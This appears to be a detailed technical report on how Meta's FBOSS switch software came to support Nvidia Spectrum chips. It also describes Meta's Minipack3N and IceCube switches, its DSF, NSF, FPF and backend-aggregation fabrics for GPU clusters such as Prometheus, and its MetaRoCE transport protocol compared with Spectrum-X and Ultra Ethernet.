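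If the link from leaf A to spine 3 breaks instead, leaf A's own chip can stop using the port immediately, and FBOSS updates the routes afterwards.

The chip also has to choose ports by queue length, and to mark packets and send pauses when a queue fills. At 51.2 terabits per second, a Spectrum-4 chip forwards nearly 1.6 billion 4,096-byte packets per second, which would give a 3-gigahertz processor core about two clock cycles per packet. FBOSS can send selected packets to the switch's processor, but only as a small sample of the traffic.

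FBOSS turns on adaptive routing, sets its thresholds, supplies the routes and reads the counters. The chip itself steers packets away from full queues, and it can continue to do so during a warm boot, when the FBOSS agent is not running. But it can't receive new routes until the agent is back, so a failure elsewhere in the network during the restart could cause more packet loss than usual.

### From Broadcom's interface to SAI

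The agent in the first public version of FBOSS could program several kinds of tables in a Broadcom chip, according to Meta's *Facebook Open Switching System (FBOSS) and Wedge in the open*. It used OpenNSL, a public Broadcom interface that passed the agent's requests to the SDK. Chip makers had traditionally kept their SDKs confidential, and code that called Broadcom's SDK directly would have revealed parts of it. Facebook could therefore publish FBOSS only after Broadcom released OpenNSL, as Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Makes Open Source Networking a Reality* reported.

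FBOSS already kept most chip-specific code behind an internal interface called HwSwitch. Each new chip family needed its own implementation of that interface, and Facebook had written two by 2018. As an example, Choi and colleagues cited a proposed implementation for a switch from Mellanox, which created the Spectrum line and was bought by Nvidia in 2020. So someone had worked on running FBOSS on Mellanox hardware at least seven years before Meta announced Minipack3N.

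In November 2021, Meta's *OCP Summit 2021* (2021) announced that FBOSS now used SAI at scale. SAI replaced OpenNSA, a Broadcom interface. Broadcom helped with the change, and Meta also worked with Cisco to run FBOSS on a Cisco chip through SAI. The engineers had to migrate equipment that was already carrying traffic, and they described the problems they found in a talk at @Scale, Meta's engineering conference.

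Before SAI, engineers would have had to port FBOSS directly to each chip and tune it, as The Next Platform's *Getting Meta* explains. With SAI, the code behind HwSwitch is largely the same for every vendor, and each vendor supplies a library that carries out the standard calls. Vendors can also add functions that are not in the standard, according to the Open Compute Project's *Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI)* (2015).

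SAI does not hide every difference between chips. Navigara's *Wei Dai* (2026), a collection of one FBOSS engineer's code changes, includes a fix from September 2026 for Broadcom switches with several chips. Before the fix, FBOSS could create a port's electrical interface before receiving all its settings, and then skip any that arrived late. The fix applies only to newer versions of Broadcom's SDK, so Meta's engineers still have to keep track of each chip's vendor and SDK version.

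### What a new chip requires

#### A SAI library

Building FBOSS for a particular chip requires the chip maker's compiled SAI library. Meta's *Building FBOSS on Docker Containers* explains where to put the library and how to select the vendor and version. Nvidia gives access to its SDK and SAI code only to applicants who sign a license agreement, so an outsider can read Meta's code for Nvidia switches but can't build a working version without Nvidia's permission.

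The library also has to cover the functions Meta needs, and Nvidia's SAI offers only a subset of what Nvidia's SDK can do. The library must support warm boot too, or every monthly update would interrupt traffic.

#### A description of the board

Two switches with the same chip can connect it to their ports differently, so FBOSS needs a table showing which of the chip's lanes lead to each port and what speeds each port can run at. Meta's *FBOSS BSP Mapping Config Generation* describes a second table, which covers the wiring that controls optical modules and lights. The manufacturer supplies both as spreadsheet files, and a program converts them into a form FBOSS can use.

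Meta's *Services Support Requirements* calls for only configuration files for the hardware services, with no switch-specific code. *Platform Manager* likewise calls for the manufacturer to describe the board's devices in a configuration file and to run the service before handing over the switch.

#### Optics

Optical modules from different makers need different settings. Meta wants manufacturers to be able to add support for new modules themselves, but Meta's *New Transceiver Onboarding* says the FBOSS team still writes all of this code. If a Spectrum switch uses modules Meta already has in other switches, much of this work is probably already done.

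#### Tests

Meta's *New Platform Onboarding* sets out the order of testing. The manufacturer must first pass all the tests of the board's drivers and hardware services, then a basic set for the agent, the SAI library and the optics. Next, two of the new switches must start up, detect each other and exchange test packets. By the end, the switch must pass every test in all the suites, including the agent's benchmarks.

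Meta's *FBOSS Platform Testing Requirements* adds stress tests. The hardware services have to run for seven days without a crash or memory leak. The manufacturer also has to restart the switch's processor at least 500 times, cut power to the whole switch another 500 times, and upgrade and downgrade all the firmware 100 times in a row. None of these tests measures how well the switch carries AI traffic, so a switch could pass them all with adaptive routing turned off.

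#### Extensions for AI features

Adaptive routing needs more setup than ordinary routing, which uses only standard SAI calls. For a Spectrum chip, FBOSS would have to turn the feature on for the right ports, limit it to RoCE traffic and possibly set the queue levels the chip uses to choose between ports. It would also have to supply weights that account for faults elsewhere in the network. Nvidia lists adaptive routing among the functions of its SDK, but its SAI covers only part of the SDK, so FBOSS may not be able to reach the feature through SAI. If the standard calls aren't enough, Nvidia could provide an extension.

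FBOSS can already store weights for routes. Navigara's *Jasmeet Bagga* (2026) includes a September 2026 fix for routes where some next hops had weights and others did not. Before the fix, FBOSS ignored all the weights in such a route, so a next hop with a weight of 5 got no more traffic than one without a weight. FBOSS now treats a missing weight as 1. The fix is for ordinary weighted routing, but Nvidia's weighted adaptive routing needs the same kind of information.

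Meta has extended SAI for AI before. The abstract of its engineers' Open Compute Project talk, *Evolving FBOSS to Support Generative AI Network Workloads* (2025), calls SAI enhancements "instrumental" in adapting FBOSS to generative AI. The talk was about joining clusters of about 4,000 GPUs into larger ones, and the abstract does not mention Nvidia's chips.

### Nvidia chips in the public code

The strongest public evidence that FBOSS supports Nvidia's chips comes from changes to its code. In July 2026, an engineer began separating the code by vendor so that Meta could build three versions of the agent: `wedge_agent` for Broadcom, `wedge_agent_csco` for Cisco and `wedge_agent_nvda` for Nvidia.

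The code also has a component for Minipack3N, called `SaiMinipack3NPlatform`. Another change that month moved two switches, Yangra and Yangra2, to a shared component, but left Minipack3N with its own because FBOSS needed two more facts about it. One is whether the chip's firmware helps set up the optical modules. FBOSS has its own optics service, which could conflict with the firmware if both tried to configure the same module. The other is whether the ports should use precoding, which encodes the electrical signal to limit bursts of errors. This depends on the signal quality on the board.

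The engineer wrote that this information should ideally come from a description file, and planned to change the Minipack3N code later. So the switch still needed some code of its own nine months after Meta announced it, though apparently not much.

Yangra and Yangra2 are probably Nvidia-based switches too. The engineer described the component they share as the counterpart of ones already made for Broadcom and Cisco, and considered using it for Minipack3N. Meta had applied a vendor's patch titled "Add Yangra2/Chenab2 platform support" in March 2026. Chenab2 may be the code name of a newer Nvidia chip. The date would fit Spectrum-6, which Meta presented in IceCube seven months later, but the patch description does not name the chip or the vendor.

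Meta's guides to FBOSS have not kept up with the code. *Agent Development* lists only six supported chips, TH to TH6, all generations of Broadcom's Tomahawk line. Someone who read only the guides could wrongly conclude that FBOSS does not run on Nvidia's chips.

These changes show that Meta's engineers were maintaining Nvidia support in 2026. They don't show how many Nvidia switches Meta runs, and none of the Nvidia-related changes mentions adaptive routing.

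### SONiC and Nvidia's own software

SONiC is another open network operating system, which Microsoft began for its own data centers. Like FBOSS, it uses SAI and came from a large company that wanted simpler software than vendors sold. Choi and colleagues wrote that SONiC is probably the closest comparison to FBOSS. They saw the main difference as SONiC being a complete Linux distribution for switches, while FBOSS is a set of programs that run on the same Linux as Meta's servers.

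SONiC is also designed for many more users. The Linux Foundation now maintains it, and according to GSI's *SONiC Overview*, it runs on chips from Broadcom, Marvell, Intel and Nvidia. Users of the free version have to test and repair it themselves, but several companies sell supported versions. FBOSS is also free to use, but Meta built it around its own management systems, so another company would have to replace or adapt those parts.

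Nvidia has supported SONiC on Spectrum switches since the days of 25- and 100-gigabit ports, according to an Nvidia blog post. Its SAI library had therefore been in use for years before Meta announced Minipack3N, and that experience probably made the FBOSS work easier. But a feature name can mean different things on different systems. The switch vendor behind cloudswit.ch describes adaptive routing in SONiC as a form of flowlet switching, and a setting designed for that might not be enough to control Spectrum-X's packet-by-packet routing.

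Nvidia's own operating system, Cumulus Linux, includes adaptive routing and documented commands for using it. Nvidia also sells monitoring software. Nvidia's *Adaptive Routing* describes a dashboard that shows queue lengths and adaptive routing events on Spectrum-4 switches, but the dashboard requires Cumulus Linux and works only with lossless RoCE. If Meta uses adaptive routing under FBOSS, its engineers have to collect that data with their own tools.

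## The switches Meta builds and the clusters they form

Since 2024 Meta has introduced three Ethernet switches of its own design for connecting large clusters, all of which run FBOSS. One uses an Nvidia chip, and another comes in Nvidia and Broadcom versions. Meta also runs FBOSS on switches from Cisco and Arista.

### From Minipack3 to IceCube

| Switch | Introduced | Switch chip | Capacity, terabits per second | Equivalent 800-gigabit ports |
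| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minipack3 | October 2024 | Broadcom Tomahawk5 | 51.2 | 64 |
| Cisco 8501 | October 2024 | Cisco Silicon One G200 | 51.2 | 64 |
| Minipack3N | October 2025 | Nvidia Spectrum-4 | 51.2 | 64 |
| IceCube | October 2026 | Broadcom Tomahawk6C or Nvidia Spectrum-6 | 102.4 | 128 |

Meta (2024) introduced Minipack3 and the Cisco 8501. Celestica builds Minipack3 to Meta's design, while Cisco designs and builds the 8501. Each switch has 64 sockets for OSFPs, a common type of pluggable optical module. To save power, neither has retimers, which are chips that clean up the electrical signal between the switch chip and a module. Both switches also work with Meta's older 200- and 400-gigabit equipment, so Meta can add them to an existing network.

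A year later, Meta put Nvidia's Spectrum-4 into the same system design and called the result Minipack3N. Meta designed this switch too, but Accton manufactures it. The circuit board around the chip presumably had to change, but the switch has the same capacity as Minipack3.

The main optical modules for these switches carry two 400-gigabit links each, according to Meta (2025), so a Minipack3N filled with them has 128 links at 400 gigabits. Nvidia's documentation for Cumulus Linux lists adaptive routing on Spectrum-4 at 400 gigabits but not at 800, so Meta's usual wiring avoids one obstacle to using the feature. The standard module reaches 3 kilometers, and in 2025 Meta added a cheaper one that reaches 500 meters, enough for most links inside a data center.

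By October 2025, Meta was already basing its newest networks on the Broadcom and Cisco switches. In the same post, Meta described Minipack3N only as an addition to its range, so the Nvidia switch was probably not yet in wide use.

IceCube has twice the capacity of these switches and goes into IcePack, Meta's first liquid-cooled rack for network equipment. Sunkad and Baldonado explain that faster switches must fit within increasingly tight power and cooling limits. IcePack follows an OCP standard for high-power racks. Meta's racks for Nvidia's GB200 systems use the same family of designs, so the network and the GPUs can probably share power and cooling equipment.

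Meta had displayed an IcePack a year earlier. ServeTheHome's *Meta IcePack Liquid-Cooled Networking Rack from OCP 2025* shows a rack with what look like twelve 64-port switches. The rack has liquid connections at the back but also fans, so liquid probably cools the hottest chips and air cools the rest. The switches have pluggable optical modules, not the co-packaged optics that Nvidia promotes for Spectrum-6. Pluggable modules use more power, but a technician can replace a broken one without disturbing the rest of the switch.

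If the finished IceCube also has 64 sockets, each socket has to carry two 800-gigabit links. Twelve IceCubes would forward about 1,200 terabits per second, as much as 24 Minipack3s.

Broadcom's new chip reached the market before Nvidia's. It was shipping in production volume by March 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories*, reported Nvidia's launch in July. Meta could therefore have started testing a Broadcom IceCube some months before an Nvidia one, although large customers often get chips early.

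### How Meta connects the switches

Meta has described three designs for connecting GPUs within a cluster and a fourth layer that joins clusters:

| Design | What it connects | How it spreads traffic | Publicly known switch chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric | Up to 18,432 accelerators in a building | Switches cut packets into cells and use every link | Broadcom Jericho3-AI and Ramon3 |
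| Non-Scheduled Fabric | Parts of very large clusters | Switches use adaptive routing | None confirmed |
| Flattened Planar Fabric | GPUs, through several separate planes | Network cards divide packets among the planes | None confirmed |
| Backend aggregation | Buildings and regions | Switches use weighted routes | Broadcom Jericho3 |

### The Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric

A traditional large switch is a cabinet with two kinds of circuit board. Line cards have the external ports, and fabric cards carry data between the line cards. The cabinet's size limits how many cards fit. In the Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF), Meta puts the equivalent of each card into a separate box and connects the boxes with optical fiber. The result can fill a building, but to the rest of the network it looks like a single switch.

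Meta developed DSF after trying several ways to improve routing on ordinary Ethernet. Besides path pinning and the central controller, Meta's *Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric* (2025) describes a version of ECMP that accounted for the load on each link. This version was hard to tune and delivered packets out of order, which slows RDMA. DSF is a scheduled fabric, like the H3C network that Tolly tested, so its switches restore the order before the data reaches the network card.

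#### One transfer

Suppose a GPU sends a gigabyte to a GPU in another rack, and both have 400-gigabit network cards. The packets first reach the leaf switch in the sender's rack, which holds them in a virtual output queue. Each of these queues holds packets for one destination port and one class of traffic, so packets for different GPUs wait in different queues.

The sender's leaf then requests credit from the destination's leaf, which is permission to send a certain amount of data. The destination's leaf grants credit only as fast as its port can pass data to the GPU. Once the sender's leaf has credit, it sends the packets as cells over all its links to the spine switches, and the destination's leaf reassembles the packets. Without competing traffic, the gigabyte takes about 20 milliseconds.

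If seven more GPUs send to the same destination and its leaf divides credit equally, each sender gets 50 gigabits per second. A card that keeps sending at full speed delivers its gigabyte to the first leaf in 20 milliseconds, but that leaf takes 160 milliseconds to send it on. When the last packet arrives, about 875 megabytes are still waiting at the first leaf.

A Spectrum-6 chip's buffer could hold less than a fifth of that backlog. The Arista leaf switch that Meta chose for DSF has 16 gigabytes of buffer, enough for eighteen such backlogs. In an ordinary network, the excess packets would collect at the last switch and could set off the chain of pauses that Gangidi and colleagues reproduced. In DSF, they wait at the switch where they enter, so they don't block the spine switches or the same GPU's packets to other destinations.

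The main disadvantages are extra delay and more equipment. Packets must wait for credit even when the network is quiet. The Arista leaf switch has only 18 ports at 800 gigabits for GPUs, plus 20 for the spine. A Minipack3N could serve 32 GPUs at that speed and still have as much bandwidth to the spine as to the GPUs.

#### From one zone to a building

The basic unit of DSF is a zone, in which spine switches connect many racks of GPUs. Each zone has two identical planes. Meta connects GPUs in the same position in different servers to the same leaf switch, so an all-reduce among them can often cross just one switch.

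A second stage of spine switches joins four zones of 4,608 accelerators each into a cluster of 18,432. This network is non-blocking, with 800 gigabits per second for each accelerator. At 18 accelerators per leaf switch, it needs 1,024 leaf switches.

#### Distant faults

DSF also has a way to deal with faults several switches away, which adaptive routing handles poorly. In what Meta calls input balanced mode, a switch should not accept more traffic for a destination than it can pass on.

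Meta gives a small example with two zones, which the second-stage spine switches connect. A leaf switch in the first zone has two uplinks, and one of them breaks:

1. The first-stage spine switch at the other end of the broken link stops advertising a route to that leaf.
2. Each second-stage spine switch still has four links that could bring traffic for the leaf from the second zone, but only two that can carry it onward. It therefore stops advertising the route on two of the four incoming links, which it picks at random.
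3. The first-stage spine switches in the second zone now have the same problem, so they stop advertising the route to half of their own leaf switches.
4. Each leaf switch in the second zone is left with half its normal capacity toward the damaged leaf.

The capacity toward the damaged leaf now matches the half speed at which it can receive. Traffic to other destinations can still use every link. But the switches need time to pass this information along, and a short collective may finish before all of them have it.

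#### Nvidia's part

All the switch chips Meta has named for DSF are Broadcom's. The leaf switches use Jericho3-AI and the spine switches use Ramon3. A Minipack3N couldn't simply replace one of these switches, because they have to exchange credits and cells in a format their chips share.

Nvidia's network cards, however, should work well with DSF. The fabric delivers standard RoCE traffic to them in order, and Meta also connects its own MTIA accelerators and cards from several other vendors to it. A DSF cluster could therefore use Nvidia GPUs and network cards throughout without any Spectrum switches.

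### The Non-Scheduled Fabric

In October 2025 Meta also introduced the Non-Scheduled Fabric (NSF), which has no credit system. It is a three-tier network of Ethernet switches with shallow buffers, low round-trip latency and adaptive routing. Meta described it as a building block for its largest clusters, such as Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio.

Buffer depth varies widely between types of switch. At full speed, a Spectrum-6 chip's buffer holds 12.5 microseconds of traffic. The buffer of the Arista leaf switch in DSF holds almost 9 milliseconds, about 700 times as long. Packets can't wait long in a shallow buffer, which keeps delays short but gives senders less time to slow down. IEEE ComSoc's *OCP 2025 Meta keynote* describes NSF as the better choice for the most latency-sensitive work. The small all-reduces in inference are an example, since their duration depends mostly on delay.

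Meta didn't name a chip when it introduced NSF, so it is unclear which switches NSF uses. Minipack3, the Cisco 8501 and Minipack3N could all work, since each has a shallow buffer and a chip that offers some form of adaptive routing.

Some weak evidence links Nvidia's Minipack3N switch to NSF. Meta introduced the two in the same post, and Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* mentions them in one sentence, though it calls the switch "Minipack3". Neither source states that Meta built one for the other.

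*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that each GPU in Prometheus's GB200 systems has two 400-gigabit ConnectX-7 network cards. If NSF chooses a path for each packet, those cards have to accept packets out of order. According to the reply on Nvidia's developer forum, Nvidia's cards block adaptive routing unless they are connected to a Spectrum switch, so the cards would be further evidence for Minipack3N.

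However, Nvidia may well make exceptions for a customer as large as Meta. NSF's adaptive routing could also mean flowlet switching, which Meta had already tested and which mostly keeps packets in order. Minipack3N is therefore a plausible switch for NSF, but its use there is unconfirmed.

### The Flattened Planar Fabric

Meta presented the Flattened Planar Fabric (FPF) in October 2026. Sunkad and Baldonado call it a multiplane network that allows larger clusters with lower latency. Several details below come from AiSeek's *Meta、OCP 2026で液冷式102.4T IceCubeスイッチとオープンネットワーク設計を発表* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of Meta's post, so they are less certain.

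In FPF, each GPU has eight 100-gigabit links, each to a switch in a separate plane. The network card divides the packets among the planes. To send a gigabyte, it would put about 125 megabytes on each link, and the transfer would take 10 milliseconds. If one link failed, the other seven could carry the gigabyte in 11.4 milliseconds.

FPF is "flattened" because it has two tiers of switches instead of three. Slower ports let each switch connect to more devices, so two tiers are enough for a very large cluster, and a small one may need only one. Arista's *Three Genius Ideas for AI Fabrics* gives the example of 4,096 ports, which take 24 switches in an ordinary two-tier network but only eight in a network with eight planes. Those eight switches could connect 512 GPUs without a second tier, because each GPU would have a link to every switch.

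#### Control of the planes

FPF also has a control plane (the software that decides where traffic goes) that covers both switches and servers. This lets a server route packets around a damaged network plane. In Nvidia's multiplane design, a card detects a distant fault when its probes go unanswered. Information from the switches could identify the fault more precisely, but it would probably arrive more slowly because software delivers it. It is not clear whether or how FPF combines the two methods.

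Oracle, another Spectrum-X customer, gives each plane in its multiplane network its own control plane, so a software bug or routing change in one plane cannot affect the others. If FPF's control plane spans all eight planes, it could coordinate them better, but a bug in it could disrupt more than one at once.

#### Which chips fit

Eight 100-gigabit links per GPU suit a 51.2-terabit switch like Minipack3N, because its Spectrum-4 chip has the most ports at that speed.

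The links suit the Spectrum-6 version of IceCube less well, because its 512 main ports would each have to run at half speed. Broadcom sells a version of Tomahawk 6 with 1,024 lanes at 100 gigabits, but it is unclear whether Tomahawk6C is that version. Meta may have built its first FPF networks with 51.2-terabit switches, or may plan faster links for the new ones.

According to AiSeek, Meta worked with Nvidia on FPF and used ideas from the development of multiplane Spectrum-X. If so, this is the closest known connection between one of Meta's networks and the full Spectrum-X platform, because Nvidia's multiplane design depends on Nvidia's network cards. But the collaboration doesn't show that Meta bought every part of Spectrum-X, since other cards, including those that run MRC, can also divide packets among planes.

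Sunkad and Baldonado add that Meta has shared its lessons from FPF with its cloud partners. Meta rents some of its computing capacity from other companies, so similar networks may appear in their data centers.

### Joining buildings with backend aggregation

When a cluster outgrows one building, Meta uses a layer called backend aggregation (BAG) to connect the buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes BAG as a "super spine" above the spine switches of each building's network. BAG can join a DSF network to an NSF network, and it connects regions. The links between a pair of regions can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second, the capacity of 20,000 to 60,000 links at 800 gigabits per second each.

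In Meta's DSF example, BAG connects five buildings. If each has a full cluster of 18,432 accelerators, the total is 92,160 accelerators. A packet leaving a building passes through a group of edge switches, which use the same hardware as DSF leaf switches. The edge switches turn the cells back into Ethernet packets and send them to BAG.

BAG has much less bandwidth than the networks below it. The oversubscription is typically about 4.5:1, and in Meta's NSF example it is 4.98:1. If every GPU in a DSF building sent data to other buildings at once, each would get about 178 of its 800 gigabits per second. Sending a gigabyte would then take 45 milliseconds instead of 10. Meta considers this sufficient because it divides models among GPUs in a way that keeps most traffic inside a building.

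Meta's description of the DSF edge does not quite match this ratio. A group of 128 edge switches provides about 2,000 ports at 800 gigabits. With 18,432 accelerators at the same speed, the ratio would be 9:1, so each building may have two such groups, perhaps one for each plane.

#### Routing between buildings

DSF distributes traffic evenly only as far as the edge switches. Beyond them, packets follow ordinary routes, and large flows can again collide on the same link. Meta considers this a smaller problem because less traffic travels there.

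Meta is also working on Hyperports, which combine several 800-gigabit ports into one inside the chip. If a random hash assigns four full-speed flows to four separate ports, all four land on different ports only 9 percent of the time. A single port with the same total bandwidth can carry all four flows without having to choose between ports.

BAG also uses BGP to weight its routes, so a route that has lost half its links can receive half as much traffic.

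Meta uses two patterns to connect BAG switches in different regions. In a planar layout, each switch connects to its counterpart in the other region. This is easy to manage, but if one switch fails, every link between the pair goes down. In a spread layout, each switch connects to several others, so one failure removes a little capacity from many routes.

Packets may also go to a switch that can no longer deliver them. Switches often advertise one combined route for many racks to save space in their tables. If one of those racks becomes unreachable, the combined route can still attract its traffic, which is then lost. Meta makes these combined routes conditional and can also move all traffic away from an affected BAG plane.

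#### Why distance requires deep buffers

Meta uses deep-buffer switches for BAG because a pause message takes time to reach the sender. Light covers a kilometer of fiber in about 5 microseconds, so on a 50-kilometer link the message takes 250 microseconds to arrive, and data already on its way keeps reaching the receiving switch for another 250 microseconds. At 800 gigabits per second, 50 megabytes arrive in those 500 microseconds, and the switch must buffer all of it to avoid dropping packets.

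Three such links would use nearly all of a Spectrum-6 chip's 160-megabyte buffer. A single 300-kilometer link would need 300 megabytes, while a 500-meter link inside a building needs only half a megabyte. Meta therefore places BAG switches close to NSF networks, whose switches have shallow buffers, and uses the links between BAG switches to cover the long distances.

Each BAG switch is a modular cabinet with up to 432 ports at 800 gigabits per second, and its line cards use Broadcom's Jericho3 chip. Nvidia sells Spectrum-XGS for connecting distant sites, but Meta has named only Broadcom's chip for this layer.

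### Prometheus and the Vera Rubin systems

Meta's New Albany site was an ordinary data center handling web traffic two years before the company described Prometheus in October 2026. The cluster now occupies several buildings, including conventional data centers and tents that Meta could put up quickly. Lee and colleagues report that it has hundreds of thousands of GPUs and will eventually have about a million. In February, Meta had written that BAG connected "tens of thousands" of GPUs in Prometheus, so either the cluster grew quickly or the earlier figure covered only part of it.

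The research group Epoch AI puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 471 megawatts and projects 1,022 megawatts when the site is complete. It estimates that the current computing capacity equals that of 536,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The site probably has fewer physical GPUs than that, since the newer models are faster.

Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase of Prometheus. While it trained the Muse Wonder models, interruptions occurred about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, which would mean one every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. Even so, goodput, roughly the share of time spent on useful work, was over 85 percent in pre-training. Better switches could recover only some of the remaining time, because servers and GPUs fail too.

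Nvidia's publicly known role in the Prometheus network is clearest at the edges, where its ConnectX-7 cards connect GB200 systems to the Ethernet network. Each GB200 system joins 72 GPUs through NVLink. BAG, at the top of the network, uses Broadcom's chips. The NSF switches in between could come from Broadcom, Cisco, Nvidia or some combination.

Nvidia's role should grow with the next generation of machines. Lee and colleagues write that a third platform, which uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, is "arriving soon" at Prometheus. Dotson reported Nvidia's announcement that Meta's Spectrum-6 network will connect directly to such systems. Meta will therefore probably install Spectrum-6 switches at Prometheus, though it could use them first at another site.

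NVLink will connect the GPUs inside each NVL72 system, and Spectrum-6 would carry traffic between systems. Nvidia designed Spectrum-6 as part of the Vera Rubin platform, but customers can choose other switches. Meta also builds IceCube with Tomahawk6C, so Spectrum-6 may not serve every Vera Rubin system Meta buys.

Nvidia and Meta expanded their partnership again later in October 2026. According to *NVIDIA Bets $3 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026), Nvidia invested $3 billion in Meta's sale of new shares, and the companies agreed to improve how Muse models run on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of optimizing the infrastructure "end to end", which could include the network. Even if Meta uses Spectrum-6 throughout a building, traffic to other buildings would probably still cross Broadcom's chips in BAG.

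## Meta's own transport protocol and how it differs from Spectrum-X

In August 2026 Meta published MetaRoCE, a transport protocol that leaves path selection, loss recovery and rate control to the network card. In Spectrum-X, the switches do much of this work. If Meta runs MetaRoCE across a cluster, it could buy Spectrum switches and leave adaptive routing, one of their main features, turned off.

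Srinivasan and colleagues call MetaRoCE a "clean-sheet" design, but programs can keep using the standard RDMA commands. Meta is releasing the specification, a software version and a set of compliance tests through OCP. In October, Sunkad and Baldonado wrote that open-source implementations were available.

### How MetaRoCE sends data

A MetaRoCE connection has many paths, and the network card spreads packets over all of them. Each path has its own UDP source port, which is one of the header fields ECMP hashes to choose a route. All packets on a path therefore take the same route, and different paths will probably take different routes. The card doesn't have to track which switches a path crosses. If a path performs badly, the card can change that path's port number, and the switches will probably send its packets over a different route.

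For each path, the card keeps a window that limits how much unacknowledged data can be in transit. It also estimates the path's round-trip time and tracks how often switches mark its packets for congestion. A congested path therefore gets less traffic while the others continue at full speed.

Every packet identifies where in memory its data belongs, so the receiving card can write the data there immediately, as in Spectrum-X and MRC. This also works for RDMA "sends", where the receiver chooses the location by setting aside buffers in advance. Each packet of a send identifies its buffer, so the card can write the data there even if earlier messages haven't arrived.

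MetaRoCE also separates the order of messages from the number of paths. In standard RoCE, a queue pair provides both an ordered stream and a share of the bandwidth, so Meta had to open many queue pairs to get more paths. Each one controlled its own rate without information about the others. A single MetaRoCE connection can carry many ordered streams, such as one per collective, over a shared set of paths.

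### What happens when a switch drops a packet

Suppose a card sends twelve packets over four paths in turn, and a switch on path C drops packet 7. Packets 8 and 12 are still waiting in a queue on path D. The receiving card has the following record:

| Path | Packets sent | Packets received | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 5, 9 | 1, 5, 9 | Nothing missing |
| B | 2, 6, 10 | 2, 6, 10 | Nothing missing |
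| C | 3, 7, 11 | 3, 11 | Packet 7 is lost |
| D | 4, 8, 12 | 4 | Packets 8 and 12 may only be late |

MetaRoCE numbers the packets on each path separately. Packets 7 and 11 used the same links and queues, so 11 could not have overtaken 7, and its arrival shows that 7 was lost. If the card instead numbered all twelve packets in one sequence, packets 7 and 8 would look the same, because packets sent after both have already arrived.

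The receiver reports this in a selective acknowledgment, a 256-bit record of which packets on a path have arrived. The sender resends packet 7 on path C. The receiver has already written packet 11 to its place in memory, 40,960 bytes past the start of the transfer. If a switch drops the last packet on a path, the receiver can't detect the gap from a later packet, so the sender has to detect the loss another way, such as with a timer.

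MetaRoCE saves a lot of bandwidth by resending only the lost packet. The standard RoCE cards in Meta's earlier network would have resent that packet and everything after it. At 800 gigabits per second, that could be about 540 packets of 4,096 bytes, the number a card sends during Meta's 22-microsecond round trip.

If each bit in the record stands for one packet, a path can have at most 256 unacknowledged packets, or about a megabyte, before the record is full. Inside a building, three paths are then enough to keep an 800-gigabit card busy. Between buildings 50 kilometers apart, the round trip takes at least 500 microseconds, so the card would need 48 paths.

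### Setting the rate from both ends

The sender raises a path's window gradually and cuts it sharply when switches mark packets. The receiver also divides its incoming bandwidth among the senders and includes each sender's share in its acknowledgments. AMD, which worked with Meta on the protocol, explains in its post about MetaRoCE that the sender uses this share to cap its window.

In Meta's protocol, if eight cards send to one card and all have 800-gigabit links, the receiver can assign each sender 100 gigabits per second, so the senders don't have to find the right rate by trial and error. Srinivasan and colleagues say that this kind of congestion clears in one or two round trips. In Spectrum-X, the sending card isn't assigned a rate and instead adjusts its own based on how long probes take.

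The first round trip is still a problem. If all eight cards start at full speed, about 15 megabytes pile up before the cards can react. With 64 senders, the backlog would be about 139 megabytes. That is nearly the whole buffer of a Spectrum-6 chip, and one port normally can't use the whole buffer. The switch would then drop packets, since MetaRoCE doesn't use PFC to pause the senders.

### Published results

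Meta and AMD tested MetaRoCE on AMD's programmable Pensando cards in a cluster of 64 servers with AMD GPUs. It had higher throughput and shorter completion times than standard RoCE in both all-reduce and all-to-all collectives. As with Nvidia's tests, the importance of this result depends on how well the engineers had tuned the standard RoCE network.

MetaRoCE kept about 86 percent of its throughput when 1 percent of packets were lost, and it still delivered useful bandwidth at 10 percent. For comparison, a simple formula gives the share of a link's capacity that standard RoCE could use when it resends everything after a loss:

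(1 − p)/(1 + pR)

where

- p is the share of packets lost
- R is the number of packets the card sends in one round trip.

A 400-gigabit card sends about 269 packets during a 22-microsecond round trip. With 1 percent loss, it would reach only 27 percent of its capacity, even before congestion control slowed it down. Resending only the lost packets would allow 99 percent in theory, so MetaRoCE lost another 13 percentage points for other reasons, perhaps because its cards slowed down or waited for missing data. A 1 percent loss rate is far higher than a healthy network should have, and standard RoCE normally runs with PFC to prevent such losses.

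The engineers also tested networks with four and eight planes and up to 4,000 simultaneous connections. Throughput rose in proportion to the number of planes. When they simulated a plane failure, the cards moved the traffic to the other planes without help from an operator or the application.

These results show that the protocol works in hardware, but 64 servers is a small cluster by Meta's standards. AMD says the protocol has moved from its Pollara 400 card to the faster Vulcano 800, and describes this as progress toward production. Meta has not said that it trained its Muse models with MetaRoCE. MRC has a longer public record of use. Araujo and colleagues report that OpenAI has used it to train models for ChatGPT and Codex.

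### Comparison with Spectrum-X and Ultra Ethernet

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, a group of companies that began work in 2023, has designed another transport for AI. The consortium published its first specification in June 2025, according to Kerner's *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* (2026). Version 1.1, from October 2026, adds support for scale-up networks and programmable congestion control.

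| | Spectrum-X | MetaRoCE | Ultra Ethernet transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What chooses the path | The card chooses the plane, and switches choose the path within it | The card | The card |
| Lossless network | Yes, with PFC | No | Optional |
| Congestion state in the card | One record per destination and plane | A window and delay estimate for each path | Typically one control loop for all paths |
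| Hardware | Spectrum switches and Nvidia cards | Cards that support MetaRoCE, and switches with ECMP and congestion marking | Cards that support Ultra Ethernet, and ordinary ECMP switches |

Ultra Ethernet is closer to MetaRoCE than to Spectrum-X. According to the network software company IP Infusion, Ultra Ethernet's main mode places packets in memory as they arrive, while another mode keeps them in order on a single path. The sender adjusts its rate using round-trip times and congestion marks. Optionally, the receiver can issue credits and switches can trim packets.

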